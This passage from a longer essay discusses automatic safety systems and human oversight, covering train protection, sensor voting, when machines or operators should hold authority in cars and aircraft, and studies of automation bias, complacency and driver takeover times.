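### Enforcing a red signal

With automatic train protection, the driver drives as usual and the machine acts only when the train is about to break a limit. Equipment on the track, or a radio link, sends the train its speed limit and the point where it must stop. An onboard computer uses the train's braking ability to work out the highest speed at which the train can still stop in time, updating it as the train gets closer. If the train goes too fast, the driver usually gets a warning. If the driver doesn't slow down, the computer applies the brakes.

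For a train that brakes at a steady rate *a*, the highest safe speed at a distance *d* from the stopping point is √(2*ad*). If *a* is 0.7 metres per second squared, the train can safely travel at about 160 km/h when it is 1,400 metres from a red signal, but at only 95 km/h at 500 metres. A driver who was still doing 160 km/h at 500 metres and then braked as hard as possible would pass the signal at nearly 130 km/h. The computer can intervene almost a kilometre earlier, when the train can still stop before the signal.

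A warning alone gives much weaker protection. Older British equipment sounded a horn as the train approached a signal at caution or danger, and applied the brakes unless the driver pressed a button. If the driver pressed the button and kept going, the equipment did nothing more. In October 1999, a train with this equipment passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with another train, killing 31 people.

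Railways also set some of the strictest reliability targets. Lundteigen notes that many railway signalling functions meet SIL 4 because railways have few other systems that could share the job, though some other industries consider that level unrealistic. For functions that work continuously, SIL 4 means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. That figure applies to the signalling function, so a train on slippery rails may still slide past the signal with its brakes on.

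### Needless shutdowns

The most practical objection to automatic trips is that some are false alarms. A spurious trip can halt a plant's production for days. It can also be dangerous, because a sudden shutdown strains equipment, and restarting the plant involves unusual conditions and more manual work. If operators could prevent most spurious trips by checking first, requiring their approval might be worth the loss of safety.

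In the invented plant, requiring approval adds about 0.01 accidents a year compared with the trip alone. If the operator prevents one needless shutdown a year, approval does less harm overall only when an accident is less than about a hundred times as bad as a needless shutdown. That could be true of a packaging line where the worst outcome is a broken machine, but it is very unlikely where an explosion could kill people.

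Engineers can often prevent spurious trips without asking anyone, by installing several sensors and combining their readings by vote. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real problem and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each check, and that the sensors fail independently.

| Sensors | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
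| Two, either of which can trip | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two, which must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three, any two of which can trip | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Using two sensors instead of one makes one kind of error rarer but the other more common. Using three with a two-out-of-three vote makes both kinds about thirty times rarer, and the vote uses hardly any of the available time because the sensors all take their readings at once. Staff may also be able to test or repair one sensor while the other two protect the plant.

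Shared causes of failure limit the benefit here too. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as ice in a shared pipe, the chance of a miss rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Adding a fourth identical sensor on the same pipe would hardly help, but adding a different type of sensor, connected somewhere else, would help much more.

### Cases missing from the specification

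Another objection is that the people who write specifications leave things out. The Prairie Island nuclear plant in Minnesota had an emergency intake line that was meant to supply cooling water after an earthquake. In 1995 the owner found that the line's test before the plant opened hadn't checked whether enough water would flow when the river was low. A new test showed that the line couldn't deliver the required flow even at normal river levels. An automatic system that started the pumps correctly could not have made up for the shortfall.

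The owner relied on operators to shut off less important uses of water. It assumed that a canal not designed to withstand earthquakes would keep working for at least an hour, giving them time to act. The NRC said that mistakes by the operators could have caused an accident that nobody had analysed, and it took enforcement action against the owner. So a gap in the specification is a reason to look for more gaps, but it doesn't show that people can fill one reliably at short notice.

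Supporters of automatic trips can accept that some gaps will remain. Their main reply is that each function can be kept narrow, so that one safe action suits nearly every cause of the problem, as with the reactor's protection system. Designers also leave room for people to act. An early American standard, ANS's *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, distinguished the actions a plant's design depends on from "unplanned" ones, which might help in situations nobody foresaw. Operators can still take unplanned actions, but designers can't count on them when calculating whether the plant is safe enough.

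### When stopping is dangerous

A trip has to put the system in a safe state, and stopping doesn't always do that. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, a train that stops in a burning tunnel may trap its passengers, and a ship that shuts down to protect its engine may drift onto rocks. Even a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down because its fuel continues to give off heat, so the crew at Salem would have had to keep water flowing after a leak.

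In many plants, engineers can deal with this by giving several independent layers of protection different safe actions. In another version of Lundteigen's tank example, the mechanical relief valve and the trip that closes the inlet still leave an expected rate of one accident in 833 years, against a target of one in 10,000. The engineers add a function that opens valves to the flare, where the plant can burn off the gas. This function fails 1 time in 20, which is poor by the standards of a SIL 3 trip, but it reduces the expected rate to one accident in about 16,700 years. It also helps if the pressure is still too high after the inlet has closed.

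This reply works only if engineers can say in advance which action is safe. Where they can't, as with hard braking in a car, letting the machine act requires a more complicated specification, and the claim that the task is narrow becomes much less convincing.

### Detectors that learn from examples

All of these arguments assume that engineers can estimate how often the machine will fail. That is much harder if the detector is a learned model, which learned its task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Lundteigen reads the current version of IEC 61508, from 2010, as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions. Her reasons are that the training data specify the task only implicitly, reviewers can't check a trained model line by line as they would ordinary code, and the model's behaviour may be hard to explain or predict.

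Engineers have had similar doubts before. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many preferred the old electrical relays, because software was harder to understand, could hide faults for years and was easy to change. Computers became acceptable in safety systems after engineers developed better ways to write and test software. The same may happen with learned models. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 joint report by the two main international standards bodies, identified possible ways to use them. Lundteigen wrote in July 2026 that work to turn the report into a formal standard was in progress.

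Testing alone is a slow way to establish a failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, engineers need about 300 demands in a row without a failure, and to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 they need about 3,000. At one real demand every ten years, even the easier test would take 3,000 years. Real demands on a conventional trip are just as rare, but its builders can use records from many similar parts to estimate how often the sensor, the logic solver and the valve each fail, and combine the results. Unlike a valve, which wears out, a learned model fails when an input differs from its training examples in some way that matters, so simulated demands are good evidence only if they resemble real ones. If engineers retrain the model, some of that evidence may no longer apply.

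Voting doesn't solve this problem either, because copies of one model share its faults, and different models may also share faults if they learned from the same data.

A plant could still use a learned model if the model had the same kind of authority that ONR recommends for operators, who can start a safety system but can't stop one that is working correctly. For example, a camera with a learned model might recognise a gas leak before the ordinary sensors reach their limit. The owner could let the camera trip the plant, leave the ordinary trip in place, and not claim that the camera reduces risk. If the model missed a leak, the ordinary trip would protect the plant as well as before, provided that nobody had neglected it because the camera seemed so good. The camera's false alarms would cause needless shutdowns, but the owner would gradually learn how often they happen.

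This arrangement needs a simpler detector as a fallback. A pressure sensor can protect a tank, but a driverless train that must recognise a person on an open track may have no equally simple alternative. Its builders would then need good evidence of how often the model fails.

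## The case for dividing authority by time and situation

A private car has much the same problem as a driverless train, because it needs a complicated detector to recognise trouble on an open road. But the car also has a driver, who usually understands the road better than the detector does, though drivers are sometimes distracted by their phones. A car that always acts on its detector will sometimes brake hard when there is no danger, while a car that must always leave the final decision to the driver can only warn someone who may not react. Supporters of divided authority therefore think that neither the driver nor the car should hold authority permanently.

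Inagaki made an early argument for this view in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995). He compared ways of dividing responsibility between an operator and a computer, allowing for operators who distrust warnings or misread the situation. He concluded that the division should change with the situation, especially where safety is at stake.

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that the main principle of human-centred automation, that "the human must have final authority over the automation", is true only in some contexts. An operator may fail to notice a danger, misunderstand it, or fail to foresee its consequences. Even an operator who avoids these errors may have no time left to act. Billings reasoned that a person who is responsible must have the authority, but Inagaki and Sheridan point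 to the opposite risk, that people will blame an operator for an accident merely because he or she formally had all the authority.

They also mention the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If that means a human must always be in control, it rules out automatic braking, which they consider necessary to avoid some accidents.

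### Who starts the transfer

Trading of authority means passing control of a function from a person to a machine, or back, while the system is running. Airline pilots do this on every flight. In Inagaki's example, they control both direction and height during take-off, hand height over to the automation during the climb, often hand over direction as well during the cruise, and may take one of them back before landing. In sharing, the person and the machine work on the same function at once, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little force to the driver's steering.

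Pilots start most of these trades themselves, which is uncontroversial. Trades that the machine starts are disputed, because people who can lose authority without agreeing to it are no longer fully in command. William Rouse, an early researcher on the subject, argued for allowing such trades because anyone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably manage without it.

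The laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews had mixed results on letting people choose when to automate a task. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people doing several tasks at once did one of them more efficiently when they could choose when to automate another. Harris and colleagues found that this choice was less useful when the workload could change suddenly, and that tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to. People seem to judge reasonably well when they need help, provided that the need grows slowly and they are not tired.

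A machine also needs a trigger for taking over. The simplest is a specified event, such as an engine failure. Designers can instead monitor the operator, for example by estimating mental load from heart rate or pupil size. But operators may dislike constant monitoring, and the readings may show overload only after it has begun.

### Warn the driver or apply the brakes

Inagaki and Sheridan built a small probability model of a car whose computer classifies the traffic ahead as safe or unsafe. "Unsafe" might mean that the car in front is braking sharply. If the traffic seems unsafe, the computer checks whether the driver is already braking, and it intervenes only if the driver doesn't seem to be.

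Let U stand for an unsafe situation, S for a safe one, A for a driver who is acting and NA for one who isn't. Quotation marks show the computer's reading, which may be wrong. So P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe. If the situation is unsafe and the driver isn't acting, a warning prevents the accident only if both checks are correct and the driver then responds:

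P(warning works) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts | warning)

Automatic braking doesn't need the driver's response:

P(braking works) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The missing factor can't be greater than 1, so braking prevents at least as many accidents as warning, assuming that the brakes work and there is still room to stop. The factor may be well below 1. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that nearly 38% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. The share among drivers in general is lower, because the sample excludes those who avoided a collision.

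The computer can also intervene when the road is safe. The probability of this false alarm is the same for both designs:

P(needless intervention) = P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

A needless warning is annoying and may lead the driver to distrust the system, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. The system could also err by intervening when the driver is already braking. This does little harm and should be rare, because a car can easily detect whether its driver is pressing the brake pedal.

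### When braking is worth the false alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of inactive drivers, and that 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. A warning then prevents an accident with probability 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.66, and automatic braking with probability 0.94. Suppose also that the computer misreads a safe situation as unsafe 1 time in 1,000, and that 1 driving episode in 10,000 is unsafe with an inactive driver. For simplicity, the driver has no reason to brake in the other episodes. A million episodes would look like this:

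| In a million episodes | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with an inactive driver | 100 | 100 |
| Accidents prevented | 66 | 94 |
| Needless interventions | 990 | 990 |

Automatic braking prevents 28 more accidents than warnings do, but it replaces 990 needless warnings with 990 needless brakings, about 35 for each extra accident prevented. So braking is better only if the harm from an accident is more than about 35 times the extra harm from braking needlessly instead of warning needlessly.

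To see how the figure moves, let C be the cost of a crash and K the extra cost of a needless braking. Let f be the false-alarm rate, q the frequency of unattended dangers, d the share of unsafe situations that the computer recognises, and r the share of drivers who respond to a warning. Braking is better when:

C / K > f(1 − q) / (q × d × (1 − r))

| Change to one input | Break-even value of C / K |
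|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 |
| Unattended dangers fall to 1 in 100,000 | 350 |
| 90% of drivers respond to a warning | 105 |
| 50% of drivers respond to a warning | 21 |
| The computer recognises only 80% of unsafe situations | 42 |
| The computer recognises only 90% of inactive drivers | 35 |

False alarms and the rarity of danger affect the comparison most. The computer's misses matter little, because when it misses a danger, it triggers neither the warning nor the brakes. The check on the driver does not affect the comparison, since it changes the accidents prevented and the needless interventions by the same proportion.

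A crash that injures someone is surely more than 35 times as bad as a jolt from needless braking. The comparison is less certain if the jolt sometimes causes a crash. If the only serious harm from needless braking were an equally bad rear-end collision, automatic braking would still be better as long as fewer than about 1 in 35 needless brakings caused one.

A computer that waits for more information can avoid some false alarms, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting makes a warning less effective because the driver has less time to respond. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's reaction time, so a car can warn early and brake late. Suppose the car checks again just before braking, and this check rules out nine in ten false alarms without dismissing any real dangers. If the car could still stop in time, it would prevent the same 94 accidents with only about 99 needless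 brakings, and the break-even ratio would fall to 3.5.

Japan's regulators had a similar argument about automatic emergency braking. Carmakers there first designed it only to make crashes less severe, because the authorities feared that drivers would stop watching the road if the car could prevent crashes altogether. A transport ministry task force later disagreed, arguing that drivers rarely see the system work and gain nothing by relying on it for the few seconds in which it operates. The task force recommended systems that avoid collisions but brake as late as possible to avoid interfering with the driver.

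Drivers seem to accept this kind of help. In driving-simulator tests by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, warnings were not effective enough when drivers disregarded them. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but were less happy for the car to block a lane change they had chosen to make. The computer made no errors in these tests, so the results can't show how drivers would have felt about the 990 needless brakings.

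### Stopping or continuing a take-off

If an engine fails on the runway, the best division of authority can change within seconds. To abandon the takeoff, the pilot must begin stopping by the decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the conditions and the runway. Close to V1, there is only a second or two to decide. Suppose an airliner's V1 is 250 km/h, it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared on its remaining engine, and it can brake at 3 metres per second squared. A two-second delay then adds nearly 190 metres to the distance it needs to stop.

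In 2000, Inagaki published a model of the decision to continue or abort a takeoff after an engine-failure alert. The model assumes that the alert may be false and that the pilot may misjudge it or hesitate. He compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer decides. Well below V1, the maximum speed at which the crew can start to abort the takeoff safely, the pilot should have the authority. Almost at V1, the computer should have it if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances. Inagaki concluded that airlines should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

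A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the answer changes as the aircraft approaches V1. One alert in five is false. The computer stops the aircraft at every alert, while the pilot can recognise a false one if there is time. A needless stop counts as a loss of 1 unit, and running off the end of the runway as a loss of 100. Well below V1, the pilot has time to think, so the pilot's expected loss per alert is close to zero and the computer's is 0.2. Suppose that close to V1 the pilot hesitates and stops too late on one alert in fifty. The pilot's expected loss then rises to 2, ten times the computer's. The pilot does better only if late stops happen on fewer than 1 alert in 500.

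Sometimes an alert comes so close to V1 that even the computer couldn't begin to stop in time. Its fast reactions don't help then. It does better because it continues the take-off, while a pilot who hesitates may try to stop with too little runway left.

### A better display

Someone who wants to keep the pilot in charge might reply that the pilot needs better information. The usual "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has a second or two to combine the message with the aircraft's speed. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested a display that combined them for the pilot and showed either "Go" or "Abort", and it worked better than the usual message.

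The old message, "Engine failure", stays true, but the new one, "Abort", may be correct when it appears and dangerous a second later. Inagaki and colleagues call such advice time-fragile and argue that it may affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. They proposed a display that shows this fragility.

In a related experiment that Inagaki also describes, a better display alone did not make people's decisions as accurate as trading authority did. Even with the new messages, some simulated take-offs ended in overruns when people kept full authority, while none did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off. Inagaki's model had shown that pilots would need a better display to keep authority throughout, and the experiment suggests that the display isn't enough. The evidence comes from a simulator, but people are unlikely to hesitate less in a real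 engine failure.

The organisers of a sprint race could divide authority in a similar way, without the danger. After a suspected false start, the recall is urgent because the sprinters tire themselves with every stride, but the disqualification can wait a few minutes. The organisers could let a machine sound the recall at once and leave the starter to decide whether anyone has broken the rule. A needless recall would take some of everyone's time and concentration, which is less serious than wrongly putting a sprinter out of the race.

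### Time and mental load

The best level of automation can also depend on the operator's workload. In Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki's simulation of a burst steam-generator tube, level 6 was fastest, but the operator's workload was lowest at level 7. The emergency procedure has seven steps, each made up of smaller ones. The researchers studied one of the smaller steps, shutting off the coolant flow in one pipe by sending a command to a valve, moving the valve and checking its position. Inagaki lists several possible measures of workload for such a study, including its peak, its average and the time above a set limit.

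Level 6 has an obvious advantage over level 5 because a busy operator doesn't hold up the procedure. At level 7, the operator doesn't have to consider a veto, which plausibly explains the lighter workload. It is less obvious why level 6 was also faster than level 7, but perhaps vetoes sometimes stopped wrong commands that the operator would have had to spend time undoing.

If the simulation is right, a plant might use level 6 when its operators have attention to spare and level 7 when they are overloaded. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) tested two levels of automation on people carrying out a simulated emergency procedure. They warn that although automation can lighten the workload, it may also leave operators less aware of the situation and give them too much or too little trust in the machine.

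### Surprise when control moves

The main practical objection is that shifting authority can confuse the crew. People can get used to a machine that always acts or never acts, but when it acts only in certain situations, they have to know both the rule and whether the machine has recognised the situation. *Operator's situation awareness under different levels of automation* (Furukawa, Inagaki and Niwa, 2000) accordingly distinguishes awareness of the equipment from awareness of the automation that controls it.

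Inagaki gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Another car cuts into the gap. The driver assumes that the system has detected this car and will slow down, but the system is still following the original car, so neither the driver nor the system brakes. Inagaki suggests that designers list every combination of which car the system is following and which car the driver thinks it is following, and then work out how each mismatch could cause a collision. A display that shows which car the system has detected would remove many of the mismatches, but it can't help if the other car cuts in too suddenly and too close.

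Frequent transfers of control also cause problems. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted people's performance. Engineers can make transfers less frequent by setting separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back, just as a thermostat uses different temperatures for turning the heating on and off.

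Giving control back may be harder than taking it. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, imagines a lane-keeping system that detects that the driver has hardly steered for a while and tries to return the steering to make him more alert. If it asks for his consent, a drowsy driver may not answer, and the system will have to keep steering. If it returns the steering first and notifies him afterwards, he may not be ready. If it gives no notice, he may watch the car drift towards the edge of the lane while he waits for the system to correct it.

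Aviation researchers have similar concerns. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Startle Update*, describes a steady rise over at least a decade in cases where an airliner's automatic flight controls disengaged, often minutes before an accident or incident. This doesn't show that the disengagements caused the accidents, since the same problem may have caused both, but the minutes before an accident are a bad time to surprise a crew. According to AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign*, Eric Geiselman and his fellow researchers want autopilots to require a pilot's acknowledgement before handing over control. Existing designs warn the pilot only after the autopilot has disengaged.

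Requiring an acknowledgement suits transfers from machine to person, provided that the machine can safely keep control for a few more seconds. It doesn't suit emergency transfers from person to machine, which happen because the person hasn't responded. Inagaki and his colleagues added a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale for these emergencies, at which the machine announces what it is going to do and does it immediately. The person can't veto the action, but is told why the car is suddenly braking.

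Even a correct takeover can reduce trust. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, asked participants to rate their trust in automation that could take over when time was short. Their trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when it was right but they disagreed with it. When it acted without allowing them to intervene, they continued to trust it if it was completely reliable, but tended to trust it less if it was highly but not perfectly reliable. Real detectors are at best highly reliable. Designers should therefore expect some drivers to resent a correct intervention, particularly if they never saw the danger.

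### Errors that affect one another

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's two checks fail independently, which may be false if, for instance, one electrical fault affects both. The assumption hardly matters in the invented example, because two checks that succeed 95% and 99% of the time will both succeed between 94% and 95% of the time, however their failures are related.

A more serious problem is that the driver's behaviour may depend on the machine's. In the example, fewer than one intervention in ten responds to a real danger, so drivers may well learn to ignore the warnings. That would strengthen the case for automatic braking. But drivers may also pay less attention because they expect the car to deal with any danger, and then they will miss more dangers.

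Inagaki reports an experiment in which this happened with alerts. Twenty students used a simulated cruise control that could slow the car by at most 2.5 metres per second squared. When the car in front braked much harder, at perhaps 6, the driver had to take over. At those rates, the gap between two cars that start at the same speed shrinks by 7 metres in the first two seconds. The students had no alert in the first three trials, then a correct alert in each of the next seven. In the eleventh trial the alert failed to sound, and the students, who had come to rely on it after only seven trials, braked significantly later.

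In the invented example, about 34 of every 100 unattended dangers end in an accident with warnings, and about 6 with automatic braking. Reliance on automatic braking would have to make unattended dangers almost six times as common before it led to more accidents than warnings do. That seems unlikely for a system that brakes once in several years, but less so for one that drivers use all day.

Inagaki and Furukawa also simulated drivers who become less attentive when their cruise control has been working well. When the car in front braked harder than the cruise control could handle, a system that only warned the driver led to significantly more collisions than systems at level 6 or 6.5. The result supports machine-initiated trading even with inattentive drivers, though it depends on how accurately the researchers modelled inattention.

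### Numbers nobody knows

Rough estimates of the probabilities and harms in these models are often good enough, although nobody knows the true values very well. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless braking, the false-alarm rate in the example could be 28 times as high before warnings became the better choice. Engineers need precise figures only near the break-even point, where the two designs do about equally well anyway.

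That reply is weaker for the take-off. Far from V1, rough estimates are enough to show that the pilot should decide. In the middle range, the answer depends on how often the particular pilot hesitates and how reliable the particular sensor is, but the designers have to set the boundary before the flight. They will therefore sometimes give authority to the computer when the pilot would have done better, or leave it with a pilot who freezes.

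The boundary is easy to recognise on a runway, because the aircraft can measure its speed. It is much harder to recognise when it depends on the situation becoming too unusual for the machine. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett complains that most autonomous systems can't recognise their own limits and call for help. Such a system can take authority from a person when a specified event occurs, but it can't be relied on to hand it back when something unspecified happens, so the person has to notice the problem unprompted.

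## Can people catch the machine's mistakes in time?

Giving a person the final decision is worthwhile only if they sometimes correct the machine, and do so soon enough to matter. But people find it hard to notice a problem unprompted after an hour of watching the machine get everything right.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two ways people fail to catch a machine's mistakes. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine did not alert them, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from it. A race starter makes an error of omission by letting an obvious false start go because the equipment gave no signal, and an error of commission by recalling a fair start because the equipment beeped.

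Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call automation bias weak when people follow the machine without checking evidence that was easy to reach, and strong when they see contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. A better display might help a starter who never looked at the runners, but it would do much less for one who saw a runner move early and still trusted the sensor. On this account, people who had no reasonable chance to check belong in neither group, because their problem is the workload.

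### A hundred events in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) ran the best-known experiment on these errors, and Skitka's final report to NASA describes it in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red.

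Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
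| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of them. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds, evidently long enough for someone watching it to notice. Students who believed the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

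The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, although Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the study as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The aided students gained about 11 correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on those it got wrong. At the same rates, the aid would have stopped helping only if it had been wrong on one event in five. This figure is rough, partly because the researchers counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it. It also gives every event the same weight, although missing an engine fire matters far more than making several radio calls on time.

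### Watching while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied complacency, the tendency to watch a reliable machine less closely than necessary. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. They were supposed to step in when the system missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some of them, at either a high or a low level, and kept changing for others.

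After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability changed. This suggests that people neglect a steady machine partly because they have other tasks, and that dividing their attention this way is sensible until the machine fails.

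Two lines of research suggest that people can't be relied on to keep watching, even when they have no other duties. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies to argue that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan. Removing the pilot's other work would probably help, but the pilot might be bored after an hour.

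### Experience, training and a second person

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that both affect experts as well as novices. They also concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training or instructions can't be relied on to prevent automation bias, which also occurs in teams. They explained both problems largely by how people direct their attention, together with too much trust in the machine. Automation bias tends to be worse when the machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps to analyse the situation.

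Professional pilots have made these errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which Mosier and others gave pilots an engine fire and a checklist that wrongly told them to shut down the healthy engine. With an automated checklist, 75% of the pilots did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. In a later study, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than less experienced ones. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when an AI system gave them a wrong suggestion, although the less experienced ones followed it more often. Expertise seems to help with some errors, but a pilot who has seen an alarm work correctly for twenty years also has more reason to trust it when it is wrong.

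Skitka tested other remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must check them, and some also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

| Remedy | Errors of omission | Errors of commission |
|---|---|---|
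| A second person | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Telling people that they must check | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| The word "Verify" on the screen | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Teaching people about the two errors | No significant effect | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 |

The most surprising result is that the second person did not help. The students missed about 31% of unannounced events on average. Two people working independently at that rate would both miss only about 10%. But the partners saw the same silent screen, and each may have expected the other to be watching it. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties. A second person with a different source of information, like the judge at the far end of a running track, might do better.

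Teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This may be because it is easier to question an instruction on the screen than to remember to look for something the screen doesn't show.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Drivers whose car sounds an alarm when they need to take over have an easier job than someone who must notice the machine's mistake without a warning. Even so, they take anywhere from 2 to 26 seconds to resume control, and the slowest times tend to come from situations that aren't urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no danger ahead. The drivers took much longer than people in earlier studies, which had mostly used urgent situations, and longer still if they had been reading a magazine.

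Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took about 3 seconds on average to take back control. They responded sooner when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and later when they were holding a phone or looking at something else.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when its alarm sounds, and a broken-down lorry is blocking the road 150 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 64 metres to stop. That leaves the driver 86 metres, or 3.1 seconds, to take over and start braking. A typical driver would only just manage it, and a large share of drivers would hit the lorry. If the alarm sounded 300 metres from the lorry, the driver would have 8.5 seconds.

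A pilot whose engine fails near the decision speed has only a second or two to act, while a reactor operator should have half an hour. The takeover times for drivers measure only how soon they touch the controls, and a driver can grab the wheel before understanding why they need to take over.

If the car doesn't recognise a danger, no alarm sounds, and the driver must notice the problem before acting. Drivers are unlikely to notice quickly if they are looking elsewhere, as the safety driver was when a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Even people who know the technology well can stop paying attention. In an email quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, said he had become so comfortable while testing the company's Autopilot in 2016 that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

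People can miss a machine's mistakes even when they have plenty of time to catch them. Kahn and colleagues describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. The people who trusted the system had enough time to ask which was more likely, that it was wrong or that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

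### Does oversight get worse as machines get better?

Some philosophers and human-factors researchers call this pattern the control problem. They argue that people supervise a machine less well as it becomes more reliable, because they have fewer reasons to pay attention. A mostly reliable machine can therefore be more dangerous than an obviously poor one. But once the machine is reliable enough, and clearly better than a person at the task, the lack of attention hardly matters. Drivers, for example, don't need to monitor their automatic gearboxes.

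The proposed remedy is to avoid machines of middling performance in high-stakes work. Designers should wait until a machine is much better than a person, or divide the job so that such machines handle some parts completely and people stay busy with the rest. In some cases they might even use a tool poor enough to keep its users suspicious.

The first half of the claim has reasonable support but needs a qualification. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people became complacent about a system when its reliability was constant, whether high or low. So complacency may depend on how consistent a machine is as well as how reliable it is.

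The second half of the claim is partly a matter of arithmetic. The people affected care about how many of the machine's errors get past the supervisor. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and its supervisor becomes less attentive as the machine improves.

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors the person catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
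| 10% | 80% | 200 |
| 5% | 50% | 250 |
| 1% | 20% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9.5 |

Between the first two rows, the machine becomes twice as good and the results get worse. After that, they improve even though the supervisor is doing less and less. If a machine's error rate falls from e₁ to e₂, and the share of errors the person catches falls from c₁ to c₂, the better machine leads to more uncaught errors only when:

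e₂(1 − c₂) > e₁(1 − c₁)

If a machine makes half as many errors, more of them will get past the person only if the share the person misses more than doubles. This is impossible if the person was already missing at least half. The students in Skitka's first experiment dealt correctly with only about 47% of the 12 events that the aid got wrong, so they missed just over six on average. An aid that made half as many mistakes would have made six, so fewer would have got through even if the students had caught none.

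So the control problem is most serious where people currently supervise well. An operator who catches nine in ten of a mediocre machine's errors could easily become careless with a better machine, while one who already approves nearly everything can't become much less vigilant.

The calculation leaves out what happens when the machine fails completely and someone has to do the job by hand. People lose skills they don't practise, so a better machine can leave a less capable person in charge when it fails. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, although the errors that a very good machine still makes may be the strange ones that a supervisor finds hardest to understand.

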